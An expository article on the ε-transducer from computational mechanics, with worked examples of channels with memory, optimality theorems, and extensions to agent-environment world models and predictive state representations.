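# The ε-transducer: Barnett and Crutchfield's theory of processes with inputs and outputs

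## From passive sequences to channels with memory

The ε-transducer (read "epsilon-transducer") is a mathematical model of a system that takes in one sequence of symbols and puts out another. Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield (2014) developed its theory at the University of California at Davis in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, which the *Journal of Statistical Physics* published a year later (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015). They ask how much structure a transformation has. For example, a retina turns light into trains of nerve impulses, and a firm turns raw materials into finished goods. Each transformation may add something to its input, discard some of it, and need to store some of it. "Structure" here means the organisation of the information about the past that bears on the future, and the amount of structure is measured in bits.

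The wider theory is called computational mechanics (the engineering field of the same name is unrelated). *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) traces its basic ideas to a 1989 paper by Crutchfield and Young. Those ideas concerned sequences that an observer can watch but not influence, and extending them to systems with inputs took several attempts. Crutchfield wrote a first account of the ε-transducer in a 1994 Berkeley physics research report, and Cosma Shalizi gave transducers with memory a chapter of his 2001 doctoral thesis, *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*. The older definition compared two pasts only by the next output they predict, with the extra condition that they still match after any next input and output. Barnett and Crutchfield compare whole futures, so they need no extra condition.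 In an appendix, they prove by induction on the length of the future that the two definitions agree.

### The ε-machine of a passive process

In this theory, a process is an infinite random sequence of symbols. The probabilities of its finite words (blocks of consecutive symbols) describe it completely. Barnett and Crutchfield consider only stationary processes, whose word probabilities don't change over time. The list of word probabilities is usually infinite, and the ε-machine provides a shorter description.

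A good first example is the Golden Mean Process, a binary sequence that never contains two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0, it is always 1.

To build the ε-machine, start with all possible infinite pasts and put two of them in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

P(future | past) = P(future | past′).

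The groups are the causal states. In the Golden Mean Process there are two of them. Every past that ends in 1 leaves the same fair coin toss ahead, so all these pasts form one state, A. Every past that ends in 0 forces a 1, and these pasts form the other state, B. (The word "causal" makes no claim about what would happen if somebody intervened in the system. It refers only to prediction.)

From state A, the process either emits a 1 and stays in A or emits a 0 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. The states and these labelled transition probabilities make up the ε-machine. The current state and the next symbol always determine the next state, a property called unifilarity, so an observer who knows the state at one time can track it from then on by reading the symbols.

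How often is the process in each state? It enters B only from A, and does so half the time it is in A, so P(B) is half of P(A). The two add up to 1, which makes them 1/3 and 2/3. The statistical complexity C_μ is the Shannon entropy of this distribution:

C_μ = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

This is the average amount of information about the past that the best predictor has to keep. Shalizi and Crutchfield justify grouping pasts into causal states by comparing this grouping with others. Any function of the past sorts pasts into groups, which can serve as candidate states. For the Golden Mean Process, one candidate is to keep the last two symbols. The three allowed pairs, 11, 01 and 10, each have probability 1/3, so storing the pair takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits on average, but it predicts no better than the last symbol alone. Putting all pasts in one group takes zero bits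 but makes predictions worse. Causal states separate pasts only when they leave an observer in what Shalizi and Crutchfield call "different conditions of ignorance about the future". Among all groupings that predict as well as the full past, causal states have the lowest entropy.

The entropy rate h_μ measures the randomness that remains even for the best predictor, in bits per symbol. For the Golden Mean Process it is easy to compute directly. In state A, which the process occupies 2/3 of the time, the next symbol is a fair coin toss and carries 1 bit. In state B it carries none. So

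h_μ = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 2/3 bit per step.

Barnett and Crutchfield's preprint gives the entropy rate here as 0.918, which cannot be right. That number is the uncertainty about the next symbol when the past is ignored. Because the next symbol depends only on the last one, the information that past and future share is this uncertainty minus the entropy rate. An entropy rate of 0.918 would make the shared information zero, but the same paragraph of the preprint correctly gives it as about 0.252 bits (0.918 − 0.667). The preprint repeats the wrong figure for the Even Process, discussed below. The figure was probably carried over from its biased coin example, where 0.918 is correct.

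The shared 0.252 bits, called the excess entropy E, is less than the 0.918 bits that a predictor must store, because the future only partly reveals the current state. If the next symbol is 0, the last one must have been a 1. But if the next symbol is 1, which happens 2/3 of the time, the last one was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and later symbols don't reveal which. On average, then, 2/3 of a bit of information about the state never appears in the future. The predictor must still store it, because it can't tell in advance which symbol will come next.

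In *Time's Barbed Arrow*, Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009) proved the general relation between C_μ and E. They built a second ε-machine that reads the sequence backwards, and showed that E is the mutual information between the states of the forward and backward machines. C_μ exceeds E by the uncertainty that remains about the forward state once the backward state is known. Predicting their example, a process that inserts random bits into a sequence, requires storing about 1.52 bits, although its past and future share only about 1.25. They warn that measuring only the shared information can make a process seem to have little structure when it has a lot.

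The gap can also vanish, as it does in the Even Process, where 1s come only in blocks of even length between 0s. Its ε-machine again has two states, one for an even count of 1s since the last 0 and one for an odd count. They have the same probabilities, 2/3 and 1/3, and the process has the same C_μ and h_μ as the Golden Mean Process. But E equals C_μ, because the number of 1s still to come before the next 0 determines whether the current state is even or odd. Two states are enough even though the Even Process has no finite Markov order, meaning that no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to predict the next one, since the current block of 1s may reach back arbitrarily far. The same difference between the length of the relevant history and the number of states appears in channels.

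### What counts as a channel

A channel assigns to each input sequence a probability distribution over output sequences. Barnett and Crutchfield define it on input sequences that are infinite in both directions, so each complete input sequence yields one output process. If the input is random, the input process and the channel together determine a joint process of input-output pairs, and averaging over the inputs gives the output process.

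The theory defines channels on infinite input sequences because a finite stretch of input may not determine the output. Consider a channel that outputs all 1s if its input contains at least one 1, and all 0s otherwise. A finite stretch of 0s leaves the output undefined, because a 1 might lie outside the stretch, but any complete infinite sequence determines it.

Two conditions narrow the field. A channel is stationary if shifting the input in time shifts the output probabilities by the same amount and changes nothing else. It follows that a stationary input process always produces a stationary output process. The other condition rules out anticipation: outputs up to time t may depend on inputs up to and including time t, but on none after that. In symbols,

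P(outputs up to t | entire input) = P(outputs up to t | inputs up to t).

The channel in the last example fails this condition because its output depends on whether a 1 will ever arrive. Barnett and Crutchfield call a channel that meets it "causal", a term that again refers to timing and prediction, not interventions. They regard the condition as mild for systems that have no access to future inputs, but caution that the choice of variables can break it. For example, researchers sometimes read a row of cells or magnetic spins from left to right as a time series, and then a site may well depend on its right-hand neighbour, which counts as the future. If the dependence reaches only N steps ahead, one can delay the output by N steps and treat the anticipation as extra memory.

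Different channels can turn the same input process into the same output process. Suppose the input and output are both sequences of fair coin tosses. The channel may copy each bit, flip it, delay it by one step, or emit new coin tosses independent of the input. Trying other input processes will not always help. A one-step delay, like copying, turns every stationary process into a statistically identical one, so the two channels have the same output statistics for any stationary input. One can distinguish them only by recording which output came with which input.

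The paired record from a single input process may not be enough to characterize the channel. Barnett and Crutchfield's example is the Odd NOT Channel, which copies the next input bit if the number of 1s in its input since the last 0 is even, and flips it if that number is odd. When the input comes from the Even Process, the channel turns 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 into 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 0. Each pair 11 becomes 10, so the output never has two 1s in a row. This output is the Golden Mean Process with 0s and 1s exchanged.

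Barnett and Crutchfield state that infinitely many channels perform this same conversion, and a family of them is easy to construct. The Odd NOT Channel outputs a 1 if it receives a 0 while the count is odd. If it instead output a 1 only with probability p in that case, each p between 0 and 1 would give a different channel. The Even Process never delivers a 0 while the count is odd, so all of these channels produce the same outputs and the same input-output pairs when driven by it.

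### How far back a channel depends on its past

Elementary information theory mostly treats memoryless channels, in which each output depends only on the input at the same moment. The probability of an output word is then a product, P(y₁|x₁) × P(y₂|x₂) and so on, and for binary symbols two numbers specify the channel completely. Examples are the identity channel, which copies its input, and the Z Channel, which transmits every 0 faithfully and in its noisiest form replaces every 1 with a coin toss. However noisy a memoryless channel is, its past does not help predict its next output, given the current input. Information theorists studied channels with a finite number of internal states as early as the 1950s, but Barnett and Crutchfield allow the output to depend on the whole joint past, meaning all earlier inputs and outputs.

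The simplest channel with memory is the one-step delay, y_t = x_{t−1}. Predicting y_t requires only the previous input, x_{t−1}. Past outputs cannot replace it, because the complete output record up to time t−1 contains the inputs only up to time t−2.

Memory can also run through the output. In the feedback XOR channel,

y_t = x_t ⊕ y_{t−1},

where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they match. One past output is enough. Could one get rid of it by substituting the rule into itself and going back through the inputs? After n substitutions the output is x_t ⊕ x_{t−1} ⊕ … ⊕ x_{t−n} ⊕ y_{t−n−1}, and an old output is still there, however large n is. For any input sequence there are two output sequences that obey the rule, each the exact opposite of the other, and the inputs cannot decide between them.

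If NOR replaces exclusive or, the inputs alone are enough to determine the output, except when the input past is all 0s. NOR gives 1 only when both arguments are 0, so any 1 in the input forces the output to 0 whatever came before. One therefore need only go back to the most recent 1, though there is no limit to how far back that may be.

Feedback XOR is also an awkward example because it is not ergodic, and Barnett and Crutchfield say they deal mainly with ergodic channels. If single long runs of the input process are statistically typical, an ergodic channel always gives a joint process with the same property. But if every input to feedback XOR is 0, the output stays forever at its starting bit, so one run shows only one of the two possible output sequences. The channel also fits poorly with the usual informal picture of a transducer. Shalizi's notebook page *Transducers* (2004) describes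 the general case as one in which a hidden state depends on the input history and the output depends on the state. In feedback XOR, the input history doesn't determine the state, which is why the theory has to work with joint pasts.

Barnett and Crutchfield sort channels by their Markov order, the length of history that fixes the channel's future behaviour. The channel Markov order R is the smallest M for which, for every L,

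P(next L outputs | whole joint past, next L inputs) = P(next L outputs | last M input-output pairs, next L inputs).

Barnett and Crutchfield define similar orders for prediction from past inputs alone or past outputs alone. In the table, "none" means that even an infinite record of that kind is not enough.

| Channel | Rule | Past inputs needed, if inputs alone | Past outputs needed, if outputs alone | Past pairs needed (R) |
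|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | copy the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | output the previous input | 1 | none | 1 |
| Feedback XOR | compare the input with the previous output | none | 1 | 1 |
| Period-2 Identity NOT | alternately copy and flip | none | none | 1 |
| Odd NOT | copy if the count of 1s is even, flip if odd | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Odd Random | copy if the count of 1s is even, toss a coin if odd | infinite | infinite | infinite |

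The Period-2 Identity NOT Channel copies at one step and flips at the next. What it does next depends only on whether the last input and output matched, which neither the input record nor the output record shows by itself. For the Odd NOT Channel, having both records shortens the history needed from infinite to a single step. If the last pair was input 1 and output 1, the channel copied a 1, so the count was even and is now odd. After any other pair, the count is even.

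Two other orders in the paper measure how much input history is needed for prediction when the complete output past is known, and how much output history is needed when the complete input past is known. The paper gives both as 1 for the Odd NOT Channel. By its own rule they should be 0, because either complete past determines whether the count is even or odd.

The Odd Random Channel differs from Odd NOT only when the count of 1s is odd, when it outputs a coin toss instead of the flipped bit. If the input and output are both 1, the channel may have copied the 1, making the count odd, or the coin may have come up 1, making the count even. Every other pair still leaves an even count. A predictor must therefore go back to the most recent pair that contains a 0 and count forward from there. With inputs such as fair coin tosses, a run of M pairs without a 0 has positive probability for every M,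 so no fixed, finite length of history is always enough.

The predictor only needs to learn from all that history whether a count is even or odd. Once a 0 has appeared in either record, the predictor can discard everything earlier and keep a single bit, updating it with each new pair. The ε-transducer is a model made of states of this kind. The memory it assigns to a channel depends on those states, not on how many symbols one might have to read to identify the current one.

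## How the ε-transducer is built and what is proved about it

The states of an ε-transducer are groups of joint pasts. Two joint pasts belong to the same group exactly when

P(future outputs | future inputs, past) = P(future outputs | future inputs, past′)

for every possible sequence of future inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield call these groups the channel's causal states. As with the ε-machine, pasts that leave an observer with the same predictions count as one. The new element is that the predictions take the future inputs as given.

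A channel fixes how outputs respond to inputs, but not which inputs arrive. Comparing pasts by their output futures alone would therefore require probabilities for the future inputs, and patterns in the input would end up in the model of the channel. For example, the Identity Channel copies its input. If that input is the Golden Mean Process, which never contains two 0s in a row, the output after a 0 is certain to be 1, but only because the next input is certain to be 1. If the next input is already known, the past doesn't help predict the output. The ε-transducer of the Identity Channel therefore has a single state and stores no information.

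One can also treat each input-output pair as a single symbol and build the ordinary ε-machine of the sequence of pairs, which Barnett and Crutchfield call the global ε-machine. For the Identity Channel driven by the Golden Mean Process, it has two states and a statistical complexity of about 0.918 bits, all of which comes from the input. The global ε-machine can also have fewer states than the channel. If the Odd NOT Channel, which has two states, receives only 0s, it outputs only 0s, and the global ε-machine has one state. Barnett and Crutchfield state that one can derive the ε-transducer from the joint process if the input process meets certain requirements. An endless run of 0s doesn't meet them, because one never observes what the channel does after a 1.

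### The Odd NOT Channel as a two-state machine

Besides its states, an ε-transducer has transition probabilities:

T_ij^(y|x) = P(output y, next state j | current state i, input x).

For each current state and input, these probabilities add up to 1 over all outputs and next states. The probability of the input itself has to come from outside the model.

The Odd NOT Channel, which copies its input after an even run of 1s and flips it after an odd run, has two causal states, "even" and "odd". An input of 0 always leads to the even state, and an input of 1 switches between the two:

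| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | 1 | Even |
| Odd | 1 | 0 | Even |

Each row has probability 1, and every other transition has probability 0. Starting from the even state, the channel turns the input 1101 into the output 1001. It outputs 1 for the first 1 and moves to the odd state, then outputs 0 for the second 1 and moves back to even. It outputs 0 for the 0 and stays in even, then outputs 1 for the last 1.

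Only the row with input 1 and output 1 leads to the odd state, so the last input-output pair always determines the state. The inputs alone or the outputs alone can leave the state undetermined for any number of steps. If the last M inputs were all 1s, the channel changed state at every step, and its current state depends on its state M steps ago. A run of M output 1s is just as ambiguous, because the input 1010… produces it from the even state and 0101… produces it from the odd state. A 0 in either record determines the state, since every row of the table with a 0 in it leads to the even state.

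Swapping the table's input and output columns also leaves it unchanged, so the channel is its own inverse once the starting state is known. For example, feeding 1001 back in from the even state returns 1101.

The Odd Random Channel, whose output is random when the count is odd, has the same two states, but some of its transition probabilities are between 0 and 1. From the odd state, either input gives output 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each and leads back to the even state. The input 1101 produces 1001 or 1101 with equal probability. In general, to find the probability of an output sequence for a given input sequence, one multiplies the transition probabilities along each path through the states, weights each product by the probability of its starting state given the earlier inputs, and adds the results. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that this calculation gives the channel's output probabilities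 exactly.

### Measuring a channel's memory

How often a channel visits each state depends on the input process, and so does the amount of information it stores. If π_X(i) is the long-run probability of state i under input process X, the channel's statistical complexity is

C_X = −Σ π_X(i) log₂ π_X(i).

Barnett and Crutchfield illustrate this with the feedforward NOR channel, which outputs 1 only if the current and previous inputs are both 0. Its two causal states correspond to the previous input. After a 1, the next output is 0 whatever the next input is, and after a 0, it is the opposite of the next input. If the channel receives only 1s, it stays in the state that follows a 1, and C_X is 0 bits. If the inputs are fair coin flips, both states are equally likely and C_X is 1 bit. If the coin is biased to give 1 with probability 0.9, C_X is about 0.469 bits.

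The number of bits the Odd NOT Channel stores also depends on its input. When the input is all 0s, the channel stays in the even state and stores 0 bits. When the input is a series of fair coin flips, it is in the even state 2/3 of the time and stores 0.918 bits. When the input alternates between 0 and 1, it spends half its time in each state and stores 1 bit.

Thompson, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *Using quantum theory to simplify input-output processes*, give C_X a practical meaning. A simulation of many copies (N) of the channel side by side, each driven by the same kind of input, can store the relevant past of all of them in about N × C_X bits. A single copy may need more, because its memory must have room for every state, however rare.

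To get a number that doesn't depend on the input, Barnett and Crutchfield take the largest value that any input process can induce:

channel complexity = sup_X C_X.

The channel complexity is 1 bit for both the feedforward NOR Channel and the Odd NOT Channel. If a channel has a finite number of states, its channel complexity is at most the logarithm of that number, but can be less. For example, the All-Is-Golden Channel outputs the Golden Mean Process regardless of its input. No input can make its two states equally likely, so its channel complexity is 0.918 bits rather than 1 bit.

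The definition of channel complexity has the same form as that of channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can transmit information. Both involve a search over inputs. But channel complexity measures only how much a predictor has to remember, so the two quantities can differ widely. The binary Identity Channel has a capacity of 1 bit per step and a complexity of zero, while the All-Is-Golden Channel has a capacity of zero and a complexity of 0.918 bits.

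### The optimality theorems

Barnett and Crutchfield first prove that the ε-transducer is unifilar: the current state and the next input-output pair determine the next state. Take two pasts in the same causal state and append the same pair (a, b) to both. The original pasts gave the same probabilities for every future, including all futures that begin with output b in response to input a. Dividing by the probability of that first step, which is also the same for both, leaves equal predictions for everything afterwards. The extended pasts therefore share a causal state too. (If the first step has probability zero, the pair never occurs and there is nothing to check.)

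The next theorem is that causal states predict as well as the whole joint past. Barnett and Crutchfield measure predictive power by the information that a model's state shares with the future outputs, given the future inputs. Any grouping of pasts is a function of the past, so it can't contain more information about the future than the past itself. Causal states reach this limit because all pasts in a causal state give the same predictions.

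No other grouping can reach the limit with less memory, because it would have to put pasts from different causal states into one group. Its prediction for that group would be a weighted average of different predictions, and averaging different probability distributions always adds uncertainty. In the Odd NOT Channel driven by fair coin flips, for example, merging the even and odd states would leave a 2/3 probability that the next input will be copied. A predictor that knows the input would then have 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the output, which the input and the original state determine completely.

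So a rival grouping of pasts that predicts as well as the full past can split causal states into smaller groups, but it can't combine parts of different ones. Barnett and Crutchfield prove this as their refinement lemma, which allows exceptions only for pasts with total probability zero. Minimality follows because each rival group determines the causal state it lies in, and a variable has at least as much entropy as anything it determines. For example, a rival for Odd NOT could store the last pair. With fair coin flips as input, the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/3 and the other two 1/6, so the rival's entropy is 1.918 bits. The causal states merge three of the four pairs, which lowers the entropy by exactly 1 bit.

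The same lemma implies that the causal states are unique. If a rival model predicts equally well and its states have the same entropy as the causal states, then each causal state must also determine the rival's state, so the two models differ only in the labels of their states.

The theorem shows that, for a given input process, the causal states minimise the entropy of the current state among all groupings of joint pasts that lose no predictive power. Because this holds for each input process, the causal states also have the lowest channel complexity of these groupings.

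Barnett and Crutchfield state minimality for any input process and measure predictive power under that same process, but the one-step delay contradicts the theorem as written. Its causal states are the two possible values of the previous input. If the input alternates between 0 and 1, each output is the opposite of the current input, so a model with one state and no memory predicts perfectly, even though C_X is 1 bit. The proof of the refinement lemma fails here because it assumes that future inputs give no further information about the current causal state, whereas alternating inputs determine it completely. The theorem holds if competing models must match the full past's predictions for every future input, including those that the current input process never produces. The definition of the causal states already uses this standard, so the fix is small.

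### Smaller models that do not predict

The restriction to groupings of pasts matters a great deal for Barnett and Crutchfield's last example, the Simple Nonunifilar Channel, which is generated by a machine with two states, A and B. In A, the channel copies its input and either stays in A or moves to B, with equal probability. In B, it either copies its input and stays in B or flips its input and moves to A, with equal probability. The machine spends half its time in each state whatever the input, so its state has an entropy of 1 bit.

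An observer can't follow these states, because a copied symbol may take the machine from A to either A or B. Only a flip reveals the state, since it always leaves the machine in A. Let n be the number of copied symbols since the last flip. By Bayes' rule, the machine is now in A with probability 1/(n+1) and in B with probability n/(n+1). The probability that the next symbol is flipped is half the probability of B, which gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on as n increases. Each value of n gives a different prediction, so each corresponds to a separate causal state, and the ε-transducer has infinitely many.

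Their long-run probabilities are (n+1)/2^(n+2), or 1/4, 1/4, 3/16, 1/8 and so on. These fall fast enough for the entropy to be finite, at about 2.71 bits, as Barnett and Crutchfield report.

Barnett and Crutchfield write that using the two-state machine would underestimate the channel's complexity as 1 bit. This is true of the memory a predictor needs, but a device that only has to produce the right outputs can manage with 1 bit, because it makes its own random choices and stores the result, which isn't in the record of past inputs and outputs. The two-state machine is a generative model rather than a predictive one, so the minimality theorem doesn't apply to it. Calling C_X "the memory of the channel" without this qualification would be a mistake, since a physical system that implements the channel may store less.

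In *AI in a vat*, a paper on building simulated environments for testing AI agents, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) made this boundary more precise. They call a model predictive if its state gives no information about future outputs beyond what the full past gives. This includes models that aren't groupings of pasts, such as one whose state also records irrelevant coin tosses. They proved that merging the equivalent states of any predictive model yields the ε-transducer. They also note that the predictive model with the lowest entropy has the fewest states, which need not be true of generative models.

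Rosas and colleagues also found a way to go below the number of states that ordinary models allow. Merging removes only states that make identical predictions, but a state can also be redundant if its predictions are a weighted sum of other states' predictions. The causal states of the Simple Nonunifilar Channel have this kind of redundancy. The probability of any future after two copied symbols (n = 2) is 4/3 times its probability after one, minus 1/3 times its probability after none. For a flip at the next step, this gives 4/3 × 1/4 − 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, which is the correct value. The weights add up to 1, as probabilities do, but one of them is negative.

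This channel doesn't need negative weights, since the states A and B model it with ordinary probabilities. Some other channels have no ordinary model that removes all such redundancy. Even when an ordinary model can remove it, Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for constructing the smallest one. If a model may use negative "quasi-probabilities", the problem becomes one of linear algebra, and a linear transformation can turn any finite model with this redundancy into one with fewer states and the same output probabilities.

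The model is hard to interpret because a next state can't be drawn with probability −1/3. Its probabilities for outputs are all correct, but it has no sequence of states that one could simulate or inspect. It also has fewer states, but this isn't a reduction in C_X, because Shannon entropy isn't defined for negative weights.

Thompson and colleagues proved that a quantum model can also save memory, storing less than C_X whenever two causal states can, for every input, emit the same output and move to the same next state.

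### Proofs and sequels left for later

Barnett and Crutchfield define the ε-transducer by starting from a channel and grouping its pasts. One can also start from a machine and require that it be unifilar, that its states all make different predictions, and that every state be reachable from every other. Barnett and Crutchfield consider this generator definition "likely equivalent" to the history definition, but they leave the proof to future work. Travers and Crutchfield proved the corresponding result for ε-machines in 2011. For the Odd NOT table, one can check directly that the definitions agree, because its two states respond differently to the next input and any joint past with at least one input-output pair determines which state the channel is in.

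Barnett and Crutchfield also announced a series of sequels. The first was to cover information measures for channels, and their references listed it as "in preparation" in 2014. No paper seems to have appeared under its announced title, *Shannon information measures and decompositions*. Later sequels were to cover composing channels, decomposing them and inverting them where possible, with algorithms for each step from joint process to ε-transducer and back. Theorems on composition appeared in 2025.

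Related work on information measures did follow. One question for the sequels was how information flows from one process to another. This flow is commonly measured with transfer entropy, which is how much one process's past improves predictions of another beyond what the other's own past provides. In *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, James and Crutchfield (2016) argue that transfer entropy fails as a measure of flow because it confuses relationships between two variables with relationships among three or more. They extend the criticism to all Shannon information measures of this type. If they are right, a sequel could not have answered the question with such measures alone and would also have needed to use the ε-transducer's state structure. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) developed information measures for agents with memory that move through structured, random environments.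 These measures track how an agent's uncertainty changes as stimuli arrive.

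## Agents and environments as two coupled channels

An agent acts on its surroundings, and what it observes next depends partly on what it did. Psychologists call this loop the perception-action cycle. Near the end of their paper, Barnett and Crutchfield suggest representing it with two coupled ε-transducers. The environment's transducer turns actions into observations, and the agent's turns observations into actions. Within the agent, sensory input feeds a model of the environment, which feeds a decision process that produces actions. They propose this as a direction for future work and give no equations, theorems or worked example.

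They also argue that the problem goes beyond statistics and machine learning, because both assume that what a system learns doesn't affect its data. That isn't true of reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and its actions change the data it receives. Reinforcement learning has had a construction very close to the ε-transducer since 2001.

Joining two channels raises a timing problem, because a channel's output may depend on its input at the same moment. Suppose the environment copies the current action as its observation, while the agent's action is always the opposite of the current observation. No pair of symbols satisfies both rules. If the agent's action is instead the opposite of the previous observation, the actions alternate between 0 and 1. When each observation is treated as the input to the next action, neither channel has any memory, so each has a single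 causal state. But the sequence of action-observation pairs has two causal states and a statistical complexity of 1 bit. The loop stores this bit in the step between an observation and the next action.

In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) describe a "cognitive agent" as a transducer that turns a stream of observations into a stream of information measures, such as how surprising each observation is. The agent observes but does not act, so its internal model is an ordinary ε-machine, and Crutchfield and Jurgens leave ε-transducers to a sequel.

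They also define how much an observation means to the agent. If observation x takes the agent's model to causal state σ, the degree of meaning is

Θ(x) = −log₂ P(σ).

In the Golden Mean Process, the symbol after a 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each has a surprise of 1 bit. But a 1 leads to the state that has probability 2/3, giving it a degree of meaning of 0.585 bits, while a 0 leads to the state that has probability 1/3, giving it 1.585 bits. The long-run average degree of meaning is the statistical complexity, 0.918 bits.

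"Meaning" here is only a change in what the agent should expect, and doesn't depend on whether the observation is good or bad for the agent. The agent's model can be wrong. An agent that applies the Golden Mean model to a strictly alternating sequence never sees a symbol that has zero probability under the model, but after every 1 it expects 0 and 1 with equal probability, although the next symbol is always 0. Knowing the ε-machine of an agent's environment isn't enough to tell which model the agent uses.

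### What an agent could learn through its interface

When the agent acts, its environment is a channel from actions to outcomes. Rosas and colleagues call this channel an interface. They compare the agent to the brain in a vat from philosophy, which receives simulated sensations and can't tell that its world is artificial. If two worlds respond to every sequence of actions with the same outcome probabilities, no agent can tell them apart through the interface.

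Their theorem that merging equivalent states turns any predictive model into the ε-transducer applies to every such interface. Two states may merge if, for every action, they give the same probability to each combination of an outcome and a next group of merged states. Computer scientists call this kind of merging bisimulation. (The definition of bisimulation in the paper compares outcomes and next groups separately, which isn't enough. Two states could both emit fair coin tosses and lead equally often to the same two groups, but one might go to the first group on heads and the other on tails. The paper's definition of a model reduction does compare them jointly.)

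One possible starting point is a model that remembers the entire history of actions and outcomes. Another is a simulator with hidden states, plus an observer who keeps a probability b(s) for each hidden state s. After action a and outcome y, the observer updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new b(s′) ∝ Σ_s P(y, s′ | s, a) b(s).

Different simulators of the same interface can have quite different hidden states, and so different belief states. But merging the beliefs that make the same predictions always yields the same ε-transducer. Merging the states of the full-history model in the same way also yields this ε-transducer.

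This limits what any agent could usefully learn about outcomes from its own history. An agent that tracks the ε-transducer's states has everything its history can contribute to prediction, and inferring more about the hidden world from that history wouldn't improve its predictions. But we can't infer from the theorem what a particular agent has learned. For example, a robot that ignores its camera has the same interface as one that uses it. An agent may fail to distinguish histories that require different predictions, store irrelevant details, or never try the actions that would reveal a difference.

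Rosas and colleagues allow the outcome to include a reward signal. The ε-transducer then predicts rewards the same way it predicts camera images. It does not rank high rewards above low ones or imply that the agent pursues reward.

The construction from 2001 is the predictive state representation, which Michael Littman and Richard Sutton introduced for reinforcement learning. It describes a history by the probabilities of "tests". A test pairs a finite sequence of future actions with a sequence of observations, and its probability is the chance of seeing those observations if those actions are taken. For example, a test's probability might be the chance that a light comes on both times if a button is pushed twice. Two histories belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probability for every test.

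As Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) explain in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, a finite predictive state representation usually stores the probabilities of a few "core tests", from which one can calculate the probabilities of all other tests. The ε-transducer instead gives each distinct set of predictions its own state. A short list of these probabilities can therefore represent infinitely many causal states.

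### Three models of one interaction

Baltieri and colleagues point out that "world model" can refer to three different things, even when all three use the same record of actions and observations:

| Model | What it takes as given | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Environment channel | future actions | future observations |
| Agent channel | future observations | future actions |
| Joint process | nothing beyond the past | both, as they will actually occur |

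The environment and agent channels each have an ε-transducer. The joint process of action-observation pairs has no input, so its model is an ε-machine, called the global ε-machine.

Their main example has an environment with one hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit with a fair coin toss, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent receives a reading of the bit, which is wrong with some probability below 1/2, for example 10%.

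An observer who knows these rules can calculate the probability p that the bit is 1. After a reset and a reading of 1, p is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. As long as the agent holds the bit, each further reading of 1 multiplies the odds by 9, and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. A run of 1s takes the odds to 81, 729 and so on without limit. If the next action is a hold, the probability of reading a 1 is

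0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × p = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Every value of p gives a different prediction, so each is a separate causal state, and the environment's ε-transducer has infinitely many. (A predictive state representation needs just one core test here, "hold once and read a 1". Its probability determines p, and p determines everything else.)

Baltieri and colleagues then connect this environment to a simple controller with three modes:

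| Mode | Action | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| α | reset | β |
| β | hold | γ after reading 1, α after reading 0 |
| γ | hold | α |

The three modes are the causal states of the agent channel. After α the next action is always a hold, after γ it is always a reset, and after β it depends on the reading.

The joint process has five causal states, each of which combines a mode with what the record implies about the bit:

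| Joint state | p | Probability of reading 1 | After reading 1 | After reading 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | irrelevant | 0.5 | β, p = 0.9 | β, p = 0.1 |
| β, p = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | γ, p = 0.988 | α |
| β, p = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | γ, p = 0.5 | α |
| γ, p = 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.89 | α | α |
| γ, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | α | α |

In the long run, the process spends 40% of its time in α, 20% in each β state, 16.4% in γ with p = 0.988 and 3.6% in γ with p = 0.5. Its statistical complexity is about 2.06 bits, of which the controller's mode alone accounts for 1.52.

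### Why the infinite model collapses, and what is lost

Only five of the infinitely many cases remain, for two reasons. The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so the odds can't keep growing. It also always resets the bit in mode α, which makes everything known about the old bit useless. When the controller returns to α, p can be 0.012, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 0.999. The environment's ε-transducer has to distinguish these five values in case the next action is a hold, but the joint model can merge them because the next action is always a reset.

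However, the joint model can also separate cases that the environment model treats as one state, so it isn't simply a coarser version of that model. For example, p = 0.9 can occur in both α and β. It is the same environment state in both modes because the same actions would have the same results, but the joint model separates the two cases because the controller is about to act differently. The joint process can also have more states than the product of the numbers of environment and agent states. Baltieri and colleagues prove that this product is an upper limit, but they assume that the pair of states is enough to predict the joint future. The copying environment and its contrary agent violate this assumption, since each has one state but their joint process has two.

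Baltieri and colleagues find a firmer connection by restricting the environment model to actions the controller might take. For those actions, the restricted model gives the usual observation probabilities. For any other action, it outputs a failure symbol and enters a sink, a state it never leaves. In the example, this model's six states are the five joint states and the sink.

In general, they prove that the restricted model can have at most one more state than the joint process. For any action a with positive probability,

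P(observation | a, past) = P(a and observation | past) / P(a | past).

If two pasts give the same probabilities for all future pairs, they allow the same actions and give the same value for this ratio at every step, so they share a state in the restricted model. The restricted model can be smaller still, because it records only whether the agent might choose an action, not how often.

The restricted model is partly a model of the controller. The next reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in state α, and also in state γ when p = 0.5. The restricted model still separates these states because the controller resets in one and holds in the other.

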